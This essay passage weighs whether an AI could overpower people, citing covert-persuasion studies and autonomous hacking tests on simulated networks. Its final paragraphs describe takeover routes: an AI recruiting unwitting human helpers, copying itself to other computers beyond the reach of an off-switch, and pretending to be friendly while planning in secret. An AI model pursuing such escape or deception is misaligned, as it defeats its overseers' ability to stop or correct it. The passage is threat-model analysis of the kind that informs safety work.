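To persuade people, an AI also has to get them into the conversation. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave 3,160 people a general-purpose chatbot to use for everyday tasks. For eight weeks, some of the chatbots argued against the user's view of universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. Others used a normal chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. Support for a basic income of $1,500 a month moved by 21 percentage points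 in the open conversation, but by only 1 point under covert persuasion, too little to distinguish from zero. On a broader measure of opinion, covert persuasion had a small but statistically significant effect, about a tenth the size of the open conversation's.

That tenth is the product of two fractions. Only about half of the people in the covert group had a conversation in which the chatbot argued its side, and those who did moved about a fifth as far as people in the open conversation. The covert arguments were weaker partly because they were brief, with about 54 words on the subject in a typical conversation, compared with 212 in the open one. People still rated the covert chatbot as more biased than a normal one and were less willing to keep using it.

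Velez and colleagues deliberately restrained their chatbot, and a company or an AI that cared less about detection could argue harder. But they also chose an issue on which they expected opinions to be easy to change. Their results don't contradict those of Hackenburg and colleagues, but they show that beating experts in a conversation is different from having power over public opinion.

Neither study tested persuasion as a means of escaping human control, which is the use that matters most in Bostrom's scenario. Escaping might require persuading only a few people with the right access. But those people would probably know they were talking to an AI and might have been warned about it, while Hackenburg and colleagues did not tell their participants whether they were talking to a person or a machine.

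### A simulated network

Hacking is on both lists too. The British government's AI Security Institute builds simulated company networks to test whether AI models can break into them without human help. The hardest, Zero Energy, went through a security review and had no deliberately planted way in, according to the institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). Those two OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run, while an earlier one, GPT-5.6 Sol, never did, according to the institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). The first model to complete the institute's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network had done so in April.

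Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the newer model succeeded in all 12 attempts, the quickest taking 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing. The paper also says this doesn't prove the model could break into a real company, because the institute had switched off the model's safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start.

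Other tests show a similar rise in ability. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 63 per cent of the easy challenges on real software and hardware, up from 14 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. It solved 39 per cent of the hard ones, up from 17 per cent. Neither model solved any in the top category, "Elite".

The very fast progress in these results supports the claim that an AI could be far ahead of humans at hacking. The results do not show that any model has reached Bostrom's standard, because the defenders of real networks can respond. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre urged organisations to reassess their resilience. People can study AI and prepare for it, and can use AI to help them, whereas gorillas cannot study a new human tool and prepare for it.

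Persuasion and hacking are also easier to test than strategy. An experimenter can score a conversation in minutes and a simulated attack in hours, but a political or military plan may take years to play out, and its result depends on what opponents do. AI's recent proofs in mathematics show great ability at one kind of research, where a computer can check the answer, but they provide little evidence about its ability to plan against people who are trying to stop it.

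### Whether weaknesses would cancel the advantage

People have used tools to make up for their lack of strength, but some weaknesses are harder to make up for. In terms of the four rules for combining abilities, the question is whether any ability an AI lacks is a weakest link.

The need for physical work might limit what AI systems could achieve through superior thinking alone. They need electricity, chips and repairs, and people still do much of the work that provides them. Research also needs physical work. Kelly points out that experiments in cell biology take months because cells grow slowly, and argues that even a physicist a thousand times smarter would learn nothing new about particles without a collider. If thinking takes 80 per cent of the time in a project and experiments take the rest, even instant thinking would make the project only five times as fast. That would still be a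 large lead over a rival, and a better researcher might also need fewer experiments.

Unreliability could be a more serious weakness, because the risk of failure grows with each step of a long plan. If each of 100 steps has a 99 per cent chance of success, the whole plan has only a 37 per cent chance. If the AI notices each failure and can try that step once more, the chance rises to 99 per cent. But in a secret plan, one failure might alert people and prevent a second try. The simulated network had nobody to alert, so a failed step reduced the models' chances much less than it might against a real company.

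An AI could make up for some weaknesses by paying people to do what it can't. Readers in the discussion of *Superintelligence 8* imagined an AI that was good only at trading shares but became rich enough to hire all the workers it needed. Another reader replied that governments would close the stock markets permanently rather than let one trader own so much. Money and contracts are useful only while other people honour them, and hired workers, unlike tools such as spears, can refuse to do what the AI wants.

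People could help an AI without knowing it, though. Employees often don't know what their work is ultimately for, and an AI would need only some people's help. Davis doubts that a superintelligence could resist "the united efforts of eight billion people", but people have rarely united on anything, and an AI with something to offer would probably find allies.

An AI's dependence on people also affects who benefits from its abilities. A horse is stronger than its rider, but the rider decides where they go. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that persuasive AI could give more influence to rich organisations that use it, or to the companies that supply it, since suppliers can decide which positions their models will argue for. In that case, AI would increase some people's power over others without dominating anyone itself.

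That arrangement lasts only as long as people can control or stop the system. Davis thinks this is easy to ensure, because a robot's builders can put a switch inside it that the robot can't reach. A switch would work for a single robot, but it wouldn't stop a program that had copied itself to other computers. The hacking skill that gave the AI its advantage could also help it copy itself.

An AI might also end its dependence on people over time, for instance by designing robots that could maintain its hardware. In Bostrom's takeover scenario, the AI first improves itself, then plans in secret while pretending to be friendly, and acts openly only when people can no longer stop it. Its weaknesses protect people in this scenario only if they discover the plan while the AI still needs their help.
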